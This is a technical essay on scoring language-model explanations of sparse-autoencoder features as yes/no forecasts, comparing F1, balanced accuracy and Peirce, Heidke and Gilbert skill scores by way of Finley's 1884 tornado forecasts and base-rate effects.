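# Scoring explanations of sparse model features with rare-event forecast verification metrics

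## Explanations as forecasts of when a feature fires

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. These parts are usually "features", which a separate, smaller network extracts from the model's internal activity. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number of features from a single extraction at between 16,384 and 262,144, which is far too many for people to label by hand. So a language model writes a short explanation of each feature, and a language model also checks the explanation by using it to predict which pieces of text make the feature active. Most features are active on very little text, so grading these predictions means deciding how much credit a yes/no prediction deserves when the right answer is nearly always "no". Meteorologists have studied this problem since 1884, when they began to grade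 tornado forecasts.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder computes f = σ(Wx + u) from the vector x, where f has many more entries than x and σ sets small values to zero. A decoder then approximates x as x̂ = Vf + v. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in f.

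Each entry of f is a feature, and it fires on a token when its value there exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. In recent dictionaries, σ either sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero or keeps only the k largest entries, so it is clear whether a feature fires. Kim and colleagues give the simple examples of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that fires on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Google DeepMind (2025) showed a feature for online scams that fires on words like "defrauding" and "Nigerian Prince".

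Features fire rarely because the penalty limits each token to a handful of non-zero entries from a very large dictionary. If k of M features are active on an average token, the average feature fires on k/M of all tokens. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which Google released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, hold from about 16,000 to a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active per token. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users choose 262,000 features with 30 to 60 active, which means the average feature fires on one token in 4,400 to 8,700. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keep 50 or 100 active features out of 32,000 to 128,000, so the average feature fires on 0.06% to 0.3% of tokens.

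These averages overstate how often a typical feature fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *SynthSAEBench* that concepts in natural data follow power laws, with a few very common and most rare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested a dictionary of 16,384 features with 160 active per token, an average rate of about 1%. They sampled 300 features and ran 10,000 windows of 32 tokens each, counting a feature as firing when its activation exceeded 0.1. Only 143 of the features fired in at least ten windows, so more than half fired in fewer than one window in a thousand.

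Features in larger dictionaries fire even less often. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of web text through a 131,000-feature dictionary for the model Gemma 2 9B. In an average layer, 30% of the features fired at most 200 times, or once in 50,000 tokens, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. A feature's firing rate therefore depends on the text, and a score that depends on the rate will change when the text changes.

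Some features, however, fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls features "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens. For the small model Pythia-70M, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports median rates of 0.8% to 1.0% in one group of features and 2.5% or higher in another. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent features and found none that fired on more than 10% of about 51 million tokens.

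A feature's firing rate also depends on whether one counts tokens or windows. A feature fires in a window if it fires on any token there, so its rate per 32-token window can be up to 32 times its rate per token, but is lower if firings cluster. A feature that fires once in 50,000 tokens fires in at most about one window in 1,600. A rate of one window in a thousand is thus ordinary for a large dictionary, and the worked example below uses it.

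### How a language model writes an explanation

Training produces features without labels. To label them, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. They then show some of the passages where a feature fired to a language model, the explainer, and ask what the passages have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens emphasised and their activations listed after each passage. One of their features fired in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

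The choice of passages affects the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest firings, the explanations were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower strengths. Sampling evenly across the range of strengths sometimes made the explanations too broad to mean much. Van der Ben and colleagues showed the ten strongest passages and asked for one or two sentences, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest plus five from each quarter of the range and asked for one sentence.

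### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The scorer is the model that tests an explanation. It receives the explanation and some test items, but not the feature's activations, and it can answer in three formats.

In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token of a text, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. The tester then compares the predictions with the real activations, usually by correlation. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons.

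Detection requires much less of the scorer, which sees a whole passage with nothing marked and answers yes or no to whether the feature fires on it. In the version that the research group EleutherAI published, each feature gets 50 passages on which it fires, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages on which it doesn't. The scorer sees them five at a time in mixed order.

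Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the explanation describes the marked tokens. EleutherAI built 70 items per feature, all from passages on which the feature fires. The marks are on tokens where the feature fires in 50 of them, and on tokens where it does not fire in the other 20. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a stored run from the public website Neuronpedia that has 20 windows in which the feature fires and five in which it does not fire at all, though tokens are marked in those five too. Both methods are called fuzzing, but a correct "no" means that the wrong tokens are marked in EleutherAI's version and that the feature does not fire anywhere in the window in Neuronpedia's.

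The formats reveal different mistakes. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation that names the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, particularly if the words are common. Detection penalizes errors about position less, because the scorer never has to identify which token the feature fired on. EleutherAI also found that simulating five examples took about 24,000 prompt tokens, compared with fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing on five examples.

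Detection and fuzzing treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts text into firing and not firing. Paulo and colleagues defend this by noting that a feature's activation is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor that gives the average non-zero value where it expects firing, and zero elsewhere, could already capture most of the variance. This approach ignores strength, so a firing barely above the threshold counts the same as the strongest one. EleutherAI found that weak firings tend to be less related to what the feature mainly picks out. An explanation's misses may therefore be mostly firings that matter little, which a count of misses cannot show.

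### The two-by-two table

Once the answers are yes or no, every test item falls into one of four cells:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts firing | a (hits) | b (false alarms) |
| Scorer predicts no firing | c (misses) | d (correct rejections) |

With n = a + b + c + d items in all, five ratios do most of the work from here on:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
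|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | (a + c) / n | share of items on which the feature fires |
| Recall, H | a / (a + c) | share of firings that the scorer predicted |
| False-alarm rate, F | b / (b + d) | share of non-firings that the scorer wrongly predicted as firings |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | share of predicted firings that were real |
| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | predicted firings divided by real firings |

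The relevant base rate for a feature is how often it fires in natural text, which may differ from the share of firing items in a test set. Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within one column of the first table, which groups items by whether the feature fired. Precision is calculated within the top row, which contains the items where the scorer predicted firing. Frequency bias is the number of predicted firings divided by the number of actual firings, which equals recall divided by precision. A value of 1 means that the scorer predicted as many firings as there were, though not necessarily the right ones.

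Meteorologists use the same table but call recall the hit rate or the probability of detection. They also use a "false-alarm ratio", b / (a + b), which is one minus precision and is easy to confuse with the false-alarm *rate*. The ratio divides b by the number of predicted firings, while the rate divides it by the number of non-firings. For a rare event, the ratio can be much larger than the rate.

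EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad. It covers the feature's firings but also many other uses of the word, so recall is high and precision is low. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Nearly everything it picks out is a real firing, so precision is high, but it misses every case with "won't", which lowers recall.

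The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million windows, so p = 0.001, and a scorer judges every window twice, once with a narrow explanation A and once with a broad explanation B.

| | Explanation A (narrow) | Explanation B (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| a (hits) | 600 | 950 |
| b (false alarms) | 200 | 19,980 |
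| c (misses) | 400 | 50 |
| d (correct rejections) | 998,800 | 979,020 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| Frequency bias | 0.8 | 20.9 |

With A, the scorer predicts 800 firings when there are really 1,000, and three in four of its predictions are right. With B, it finds nearly every firing, but it predicts 20,930 of them, and only about one in 22 is real. B's false-alarm rate is 0.02, which across 999,000 silent windows produces 19,980 false alarms against 950 hits, so its false-alarm ratio is above 0.95. Which explanation is better depends on what a reader wants from it. A reader who uses B to guess what the feature stands for will be wrong about most of the text it covers, but using A means missing two firings in five.

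### Where the weather analogy is loose

"Prediction" here means only that the scorer does not see the feature's activation. The text is fixed, and the tester can compute the activation exactly and repeat the computation. If a feature rarely fires, the tester can run more text until it has fired often enough. A tornado forecaster has to wait for the weather, and a forecast of no tornado may be recorded as correct because nobody saw the tornado that occurred.

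A scorer must apply an explanation to produce a forecast, so the four counts describe the explanation and scorer together. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores changed with the size of the scorer even when the explanation stayed the same, although scores from different scorers did correlate. A vague explanation can be read more or less loosely, and a looser reading raises both hits and false alarms. A low score does not always mean that the explanation or the scorer is poor. Kim and colleagues point out that some features fire on unrelated passages, and no short text could predict those well.

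The greatest difference from weather forecasting is that the tester of an explanation chooses the cases, whereas the mix of tornadoes and quiet days in a season occurs naturally. Testers select items partly because filling in a million-window table like those for A and B would take about 150 million prompt tokens for one explanation of one feature, by EleutherAI's figures. They instead use a few dozen items and make firings far more common among them than in natural text. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten firing and ten random silent passages for detection, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to 50 of each. Balancing the test set this way also affects precision and accuracy.

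The tester also chooses the kind of silent passage. Random ones are mostly easy because they have nothing to do with the explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds a harder set of passages, in which a similar feature fires and the one under test does not. EleutherAI tried a similar scheme after warning that random passages are a weak test of precision. For the "stop" feature, a random passage will seldom contain the word "stop", so a scorer with the over-broad explanation will correctly answer "no" to nearly every one.

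## Skill scores for yes/no forecasts, from the 1884 tornado dispute

### Finley's forecasts and the accuracy paradox

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a tornado forecasting experiment that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran in the spring of 1884. Twice a day, Finley used the latest surface weather map to state whether the next eight hours (sometimes sixteen) were favourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and counted it as correct if a funnel-shaped cloud appeared in the district during that time. He made 2,803 forecasts between March and May.

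| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tornado | 28 (a) | 72 (b) | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 (c) | 2,680 (d) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of forecasts that were right, which for the whole table is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. He would have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado, because there was no tornado in 2,752 of the cases. Within weeks, a letter in *Science* pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time. This problem is now called the "accuracy paradox", but it is as old as the study of forecast quality, as *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) points out.

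Accuracy also hardly changes with the quality of the warnings. In March, 6 of Finley's 43 tornado forecasts came true, and his accuracy was 94.3%. For the eight-hour periods in May, 8 of 10 came true, and his accuracy was 98.6%.

For a feature that fires on one window in a thousand, a scorer that always answers "no" is 99.9% accurate. In the worked example, the scorer is 99.94% accurate with the narrow explanation A and only 98.0% accurate with the broad explanation B. B is therefore less accurate than always answering "no", even though it lets the scorer find 95% of the firings.

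### Discounting the lucky hits

The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied to Finley in September 1884. He saw a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, and his first remedy was to leave the correct rejections out:

critical success index = a / (a + b + c) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

This is the share of correct forecasts among all cases where a tornado was forecast, occurred, or both. Gilbert himself thought it was inadequate because its value depends on how common tornadoes are. Some hits happen by chance, and more of them do when tornadoes are frequent.

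He therefore worked out how many hits to expect from luck alone. Imagine a forecaster who issues the same 100 tornado forecasts but scatters them at random over the 2,803 cases. Tornadoes occur in 51 / 2,803 of the cases, so that share of the random forecasts should come true:

chance hits, a₀ = (a + b)(a + c) / n = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82

Finley had 28 hits, about 15 times as many, so he plainly had some skill. Gilbert subtracted the chance hits from both the top and the bottom of his first ratio:

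Gilbert score = (a − a₀) / (a + b + c − a₀) = 26.18 / 121.18 = 0.216

Most meteorologists know this second measure as the equitable threat score. The names are easy to confuse in the older papers, since Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calls the first measure the "Gilbert skill score".

The same correction rescues accuracy. A random forecaster with Finley's totals would also get d₀ = 2,752 × 2,703 / 2,803 = 2,653.8 correct rejections, for 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all. Finley got 2,708 right, which is 52.4 more than chance, and a perfect forecaster would have got 147.4 more than chance:

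Heidke score = (a + d − a₀ − d₀) / (n − a₀ − d₀) = 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.355

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle wrote this formula in 1888 but dismissed it as having no scientific value. It is now called the Heidke skill score, after the meteorologist who published it in 1926, and other fields call it Cohen's kappa. An equivalent form, 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)], is easier to compute from the counts.

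### Peirce's infallible forecaster and the odds ratio

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route in November 1884. Suppose an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts, and somebody who knows nothing makes the rest, saying "tornado" at random a share r of the time. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado in his share and raises no false alarms. The other one says "tornado" equally often whether or not a tornado is coming. Recall and the false-alarm rate are then

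H = i + (1 − i)r and F = (1 − i)r

and subtracting one from the other removes r:

Peirce score = i = H − F = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's table looks like that of a forecaster who was infallible 52% of the time and guessed "tornado" in about one case in 18 the rest of the time. In terms of the four counts, the score is (ad − bc) / [(a + c)(b + d)].

Stephenson recommended the odds ratio, which medical researchers use to compare treatments. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. When a tornado occurred, the odds that Finley had forecast it were 0.549 / 0.451 = 1.22. When none occurred, the odds that he had forecast one were 0.027. The first figure divided by the second is

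odds ratio = ad / bc = (28 × 2,680) / (72 × 23) = 45.3

An odds ratio of 1 means no skill. Like the Peirce score, the odds ratio depends only on H and F, so it is independent of the base rate. But it becomes zero, infinite or undefined when any cell is empty. For example, one hit, no false alarms and any number of misses give an infinite odds ratio. Stephenson advises special care when a count is below five. Empty cells are a practical problem for detection tests, because a scorer given ten or twenty easy silent passages will often raise no false alarms.

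### The same scores under other names

Several of these measures are in everyday use in machine learning. Take the set of windows where the scorer predicts firing and the set where the feature fires. The two sets share a windows, and together they cover a + b + c, so the critical success index is their intersection over union, also called the Jaccard coefficient. F1, the usual average of precision and recall, equals 2a / (2a + b + c). Dividing top and bottom by a + b + c turns this into

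F1 = 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI)

where CSI is the critical success index. F1 rises whenever the index rises, so the two always put explanations in the same order. For Finley, F1 is 0.371.

The same function relates the Heidke score to the Gilbert score, so these two also agree on every ranking. When events are rare, few hits are expected by chance, so the correction is small and the Heidke score is close to F1. For Finley's forecasts, the Heidke score is 0.355 and F1 is 0.371.

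Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-firings that the scorer correctly rejects:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2 = (1 + Peirce score) / 2

Interpretability papers that report balanced accuracy are therefore reporting the Peirce score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when the test set has equal numbers of firing and silent items. A detection accuracy of 0.75 on such a set corresponds to a Peirce score of 0.5, roughly what Finley achieved.

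The table below sets Finley's results beside those of explanations A and B, computed from the million-window counts given earlier.

| Score | Also known as | Finley | A (narrow) | B (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical success index | threat score, intersection over union | 0.228 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| F1 | Dice coefficient | 0.371 | 0.667 | 0.087 |
| Gilbert | equitable threat score | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
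| Heidke | Cohen's kappa | 0.355 | 0.666 | 0.085 |
| Odds ratio | cross-product ratio | 45 | 7,491 | 931 |
| Peirce | true skill statistic, Youden's J | 0.523 | 0.600 | 0.930 |
| Balanced accuracy | (1 + Peirce) / 2 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.965 |

A is far ahead on the first five measures, and B is far ahead on the last two. The gaps are much too large to come from sampling, since both explanations were scored on the same 1,000 firings. The measures differ in how heavily they penalize false alarms. Switching from A to B adds 350 hits and 19,780 false alarms, or about 57 false alarms per extra hit. Each hit adds 1/1,000 to the Peirce score and each false alarm subtracts 1/999,000, so the score rises as long as each extra hit brings fewer than 999 false alarms. Starting from A, F1 would fall if each extra hit brought more than two.

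Finley's own scores are much less certain. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) gives standard errors of 0.069 for his Peirce score, 0.058 for his Heidke score and 14 for his odds ratio. Nearly all the uncertainty in the Peirce score comes from recall, which was measured on only 51 tornadoes. Some detection tests use ten passages on which the feature fires, and the standard error of a recall near one half is then about 0.16.

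### Equitability

One way to choose between the measures is to compare the scores they give a forecaster who knows nothing. In 1992 Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed that a score should be "equitable", and Hogan and colleagues separate their definition into two requirements. First, all forecasters without knowledge must have the same expected score, whether they say yes at random with any probability or always give the same answer. Second, the score must be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the base rate. Only the Peirce score and linear rescalings of it satisfy both requirements.

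All forecasts made without skill should earn the same score, because if one kind of guessing earns more than another, a forecaster with some skill can finish below one with none. F1 has this fault. On a balanced test set, a scorer that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A scorer that finds 60% of the firings with a false-alarm rate of 30% has information about the feature, but its F1 is only 0.63. Their Peirce scores are 0 and 0.3, respectively.

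Ebert and Milne show that F1 and the critical success index exceed their chance values whenever ad is greater than bc, which is the condition for doing better than chance. But the chance value depends on the totals in the table. An F1 of 0.1 is poor on a balanced test but impressive for a feature with a base rate of 0.001, where always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.002. A reader who sees only the F1 can't tell which case applies.

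The Gilbert score acquired the name "equitable threat score" in the early 1990s, because forecasting "yes" every time and forecasting "no" every time both earn zero. Hogan and colleagues showed that random guessing earns slightly more than zero. Their first example has four cases, two of them events. Suppose that a forecaster picks two cases at random. There are three possible results:

| Hits | Probability | Gilbert score | Heidke score |
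|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Expected score | | 1/9 | 0 |

Gilbert's correction gives a score of zero to a table with exactly the number of hits expected by chance. But the score rises more steeply with each additional hit, so a lucky guesser gains more than an unlucky one loses, and random guessing earns a positive score on average. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, which is why Hogan and colleagues call the score "asymptotically equitable". A random guesser's expected score is less than 0.01 above about 30 forecasts, and 0.0001 with Finley's 2,803. A detection test with ten firing and ten silent passages has fewer than 30 forecasts, but a bias of about 0.01 is trivial next to the sampling error of such a test.

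The odds ratio is worse. Its expected value for a guesser is infinite because some random tables have an empty cell. Stephenson's version, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, has an expected value of −0.14 for random forecasts with Finley's totals, even though the average of those tables scores zero.

Heidke meets the requirement about ignorant forecasters for samples of any size, but fails the one about weights because its weights change with the number of "yes" forecasts. Hogan and colleagues argue that this second requirement has little merit and should be dropped, partly because it excludes the nonlinear scores that meteorologists later designed for very rare events. They seem right, since a score can be fair to guessers without being a weighted sum. Equitability is a good reason to distrust F1 on balanced tests, but it gives no reason to prefer Heidke, which favours A, over Peirce, which favours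 B, or the reverse.

### Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne, two philosophers at the University of Stirling, propose three conditions for a measure of skill in forecasting rare and severe events. They conclude that Peirce's score is the only one in the literature that meets all three.

They require that a score correct for chance. This requirement rules out accuracy and, for the reason given above, counts against F1 and the critical success index.

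Ebert and Milne call the next condition "direction of fit", an idea they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A forecaster is like the detective, because the forecasts have to match the weather. A measure of skill should therefore take what happened as fixed and measure how well the forecasts matched it, as recall and the false-alarm rate both do. Precision instead takes the forecasts as fixed and measures how many of them came true. F1 combines precision with recall, so in their view one of its components has the wrong direction of fit.

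Heidke fails this condition more subtly. Its denominator is the number of cases a perfect forecaster would get right, which is all n, minus the number expected to be right by chance given the actual forecaster's totals. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts, but a perfect forecaster would have issued 51, so the chance correction is wrong for a perfect forecaster. Using the perfect forecaster's totals in the denominator turns the Heidke formula into Peirce's, which is probably the best purely formal argument for Peirce over Heidke.

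For the last condition, Ebert and Milne want the score to penalize misses more than false alarms, because failing to forecast a tornado is usually worse than forecasting one that never comes. They compare two sets of forecasts, each with 5 hits and 500 correct rejections. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both are 98.8% accurate and have a Heidke score of 0.619, but the Peirce score is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second. The comparison is slightly unfair because the sets contain 6 and 10 events, so they cannot be forecasts of the same weather. Ebert and Milne grant that the Heidke score still gives forecasters the right incentive, because when events are rare, an additional miss lowers it more than an additional false alarm does.

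The choice of score affects how many warnings are issued. Ebert and Milne apply both scores to a 2004 study of avalanches, which issued a warning if at least k of the most similar past days had had an avalanche. In the Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. In the Scottish data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. Choosing k by the Peirce score therefore leads to more warnings in both countries, although in Switzerland at least 70% of warnings were false at every setting. R. S. Purves, who co-wrote the 2004 study, refereed Ebert and Milne's paper.

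Correction for chance carries over to explanations of features. The argument about direction of fit does too, because the feature's activations are fixed and the explanation has to match them, but it only addresses what counts as the forecaster's skill. A user may have a different question. Someone who has just heard a tornado warning wants to know how often such warnings come true, which is precision. Someone who wants to use a feature labeled "online scams" to find scams likewise needs to know how much of what the label covers makes the feature fire. Henry Farquhar, who first complained in 1884 about mixing the two directions, accepted that either could be used alone "with perfect propriety".

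The condition about errors does not apply to explanations of model features. Ebert and Milne say that it is distinctive of severe events, where a miss may lead to deaths. Nobody is hurt when an explanation fails to cover a firing, and the firings it misses may be mostly weak ones. Without this condition, their case for preferring Peirce to Heidke depends on the coherence of the denominator.

### Whether the Peirce score is only recall

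Charles Doswell and colleagues made the standard objection to the Peirce score in 1990: for rare events, it approaches plain recall. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page, explains that this happens because correct rejections outnumber everything else in the table. They enlarge the denominator of the false-alarm rate, so even a large b has little effect on the score. Finley's 72 false alarms took only 0.026 off his recall of 0.549. Stephenson calls this a weakness, since practically all of the score comes from the 28 hits and 23 misses.

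Doubling Finley's false alarms to 144 would lower his precision from 28% to 16% and his Heidke score from 0.355 to 0.229. It would lower his Peirce score only from 0.523 to 0.497, a change well within that score's standard error.

A formula in Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, shows how far this can go:

F = (frequency bias − H) × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.001, explanation B has a frequency bias of 20.9 and an F of only 0.02. A scorer could predict twenty times too many firings for any feature this rare and lose no more than 0.02 from its Peirce score. B's false alarms would have to rise from 19,980 to about 350,000 before its Peirce score fell to A's, and by then only one in 370 of its predicted firings would be real. (For still rarer events the trouble spreads to other scores, since Stephenson and colleagues show that Heidke, Gilbert and Peirce normally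 all sink towards zero.)

Ebert and Milne accept the arithmetic and acknowledge that the Peirce score encourages more overforecasting than the Heidke score. They regard this as a consequence of penalizing misses properly. They say the acceptable amount of overforecasting depends on the event and on how people respond to warnings.

That reply is reasonable for tornadoes and avalanches, but less so for features, because the penalty depends on the base rate, p. The score penalizes a miss (1 − p) / p times as heavily as a false alarm, which is 54 times for Finley's tornadoes, 999 times for a feature that fires on one window in a thousand, and about 50,000 times for one that fires on one in 50,000. A missed firing does not become fifty times more serious because the feature is fifty times rarer. Ebert and Milne could rightly answer that any score must weigh the two errors somehow and that F1's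 weighting is no better justified, but F1 at least falls when most of the predicted firings are false, which is the usual fault of an over-broad explanation.

Hogan and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of bias next to any measure of skill, which avoids part of the dispute. Once the base rate and the number of cases are known, a two-by-two table still has two free quantities, and no single score can express both. For example, explanation B looks excellent if only its Peirce score of 0.93 is reported. Adding its frequency bias of 20.9 shows that B covers nearly all of the feature's firings but also about twenty times as much text as it should.

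## How the base rate changes precision, recall and balanced accuracy

A balanced test set would hide explanation B's frequency bias of 20.9. Apart from sampling error, making firings common barely changes recall or the false-alarm rate, but it greatly changes precision. It also leaves too few silent passages to measure the false-alarm rates that matter for a rare feature.

### From the test set to natural text

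Take n windows of natural text. The feature fires on pn of them, and the scorer correctly predicts Hpn of those firings. The feature is silent on the other (1 − p)n, and the scorer wrongly predicts firing on F(1 − p)n of these. Dividing the hits by all predicted firings gives precision, and n cancels:

precision = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to the two-by-two table. Written as odds, it separates the forecaster from the base rate:

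precision / (1 − precision) = (H / F) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose recall (H) is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate (F) is 0.05, so H / F is 18. On a balanced test set the second factor, p / (1 − p), is 1, so the odds that a predicted firing is real are 18 to 1 and precision is 0.95. In natural text with p = 0.001, the second factor is 1/999, so the odds are 18 to 999 and precision is 0.018. There, the same explanation and scorer produce about 55 false alarms for every hit.

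| Base rate | Precision with H = 0.9, F = 0.05 | Explanation A (narrow) | Explanation B (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (balanced test set) | 0.947 | 0.9997 | 0.979 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.997 | 0.841 |
| 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.968 | 0.324 |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.750 | 0.045 |
| 0.00002 (one window in 50,000) | 0.0004 | 0.057 | 0.0009 |

Precision exceeds one half only if F is below Hp / (1 − p), which for a rare feature is slightly less than the base rate. For a feature that fires on one window in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces at least ten false alarms per hit.

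### Two explanations on a balanced test

If the scorer receives 50 windows where the feature fires and 50 random windows where it does not, then with A it should find 30 of the firings and raise no false alarms, since the expected number is 0.01. With B it should find about 47 and raise one false alarm.

| | A (narrow) | B (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 | 30 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 50 | 0 | 1 |
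| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Precision in the test set | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| F1 in the test set | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| F1 in natural text | 0.67 | 0.09 |

On the balanced set, B looks much better than A. Balanced accuracy, which is the Peirce score rescaled, was also higher for B in natural text. F1 was higher for A in natural text but is higher for B here, because F1 depends on precision, which is close to 1 on a balanced set for all but very poor explanations.

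Switching from accuracy to F1 therefore doesn't solve the problem if the test set stays balanced. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) reported F1 because accuracy can mislead when features are silent far more often than they fire. But they calculated it on 50 firing and 50 random silent passages, so their F1 uses a base rate of one half. They also reported an average that gives more weight to features that fire often, but each feature's F1 still comes from the balanced set.

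A careful tester could put the true base rate back into the formula. For B this gives a precision of 0.045, which happens to be right. But an estimate of F from a single false alarm is very uncertain. One false alarm in 50 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any F from 0.05% to 10.6%, and so with any precision from 1% to 65%. In more than a third of such tests, B would raise no false alarms.

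A had no false alarms, so the tester can use the "rule of three" to bound its true false-alarm rate, F. The chance of no false alarms in n silent windows is (1 − F)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once F exceeds roughly 3/n. With 50 windows, F could still be about 6%. At that rate, precision is below 2% even with perfect recall, and about 1% with A's recall of 0.6. A's results are therefore consistent with a precision anywhere from about 1% to 100%.

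### What current pipelines sample

Most pipelines use fewer than 50 silent passages. Paulo and colleagues scored their main set of features on 100 firing and 100 silent passages, although they say a feature fires on less than 0.01% of relevant text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used four firing and four silent passages and took the harmonic mean of the share of firings accepted and the share of silent passages rejected. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages per feature: two with the strongest firings, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used 20 firing passages, ten with zero activation and ten "near misses".

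| Test | Firing passages | Random silent passages | Highest F that fits no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| Quirke and colleagues | 50 | 50 | 6% |
| *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* | 20 | 10, plus 10 near misses | 26% |
| *SAEBench* | 4 | 10 | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 53% |

For p = 0.001, the last column would have to be below 0.1% before a clean record implied that most predicted firings were real.

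SAEBench also uses plain accuracy, which depends on the mix of passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the calculation. A passage counts as firing if its activation exceeds 1% of the highest seen, and the score is the share of the 14 passages judged correctly. If none of the ten random passages fires, always answering "no" scores 71%. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes its test as SAEBench's but lists two top passages, ten sampled by activation and two random. That may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the test was run that way, always answering "yes" would score 86%. Explanation A would score about 0.89 on the first mix and 0.66 on the second, while B would score at least 0.95 on both.

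### The price of counting false alarms

A few hundred random silent windows are enough to show that B has a higher false-alarm rate than A. With 150 windows, B has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With 400, B raises about eight and A probably raises none. There is then an 80% chance that B is wrong and A is right on at least six windows, the minimum needed for a significant difference at the 5% level in a sign test.

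Showing that A is precise takes far more windows. If A raises no false alarms in 400 windows, its precision could still be as low as 7%. No false alarms in 5,000 windows would put its precision above one half, but A's actual false-alarm rate is 0.0002, so it would usually raise one or two in that many. Measuring that rate to within about a third requires some 50,000 windows, which should contain ten false alarms. For a feature that fires on one window in 50,000, even showing that precision is above one half requires 250,000 windows without a false alarm.

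Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 for 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature. At that price, scoring 50,000 windows would cost about $3 per feature, or nearly $400,000 for a dictionary of 131,000 features.

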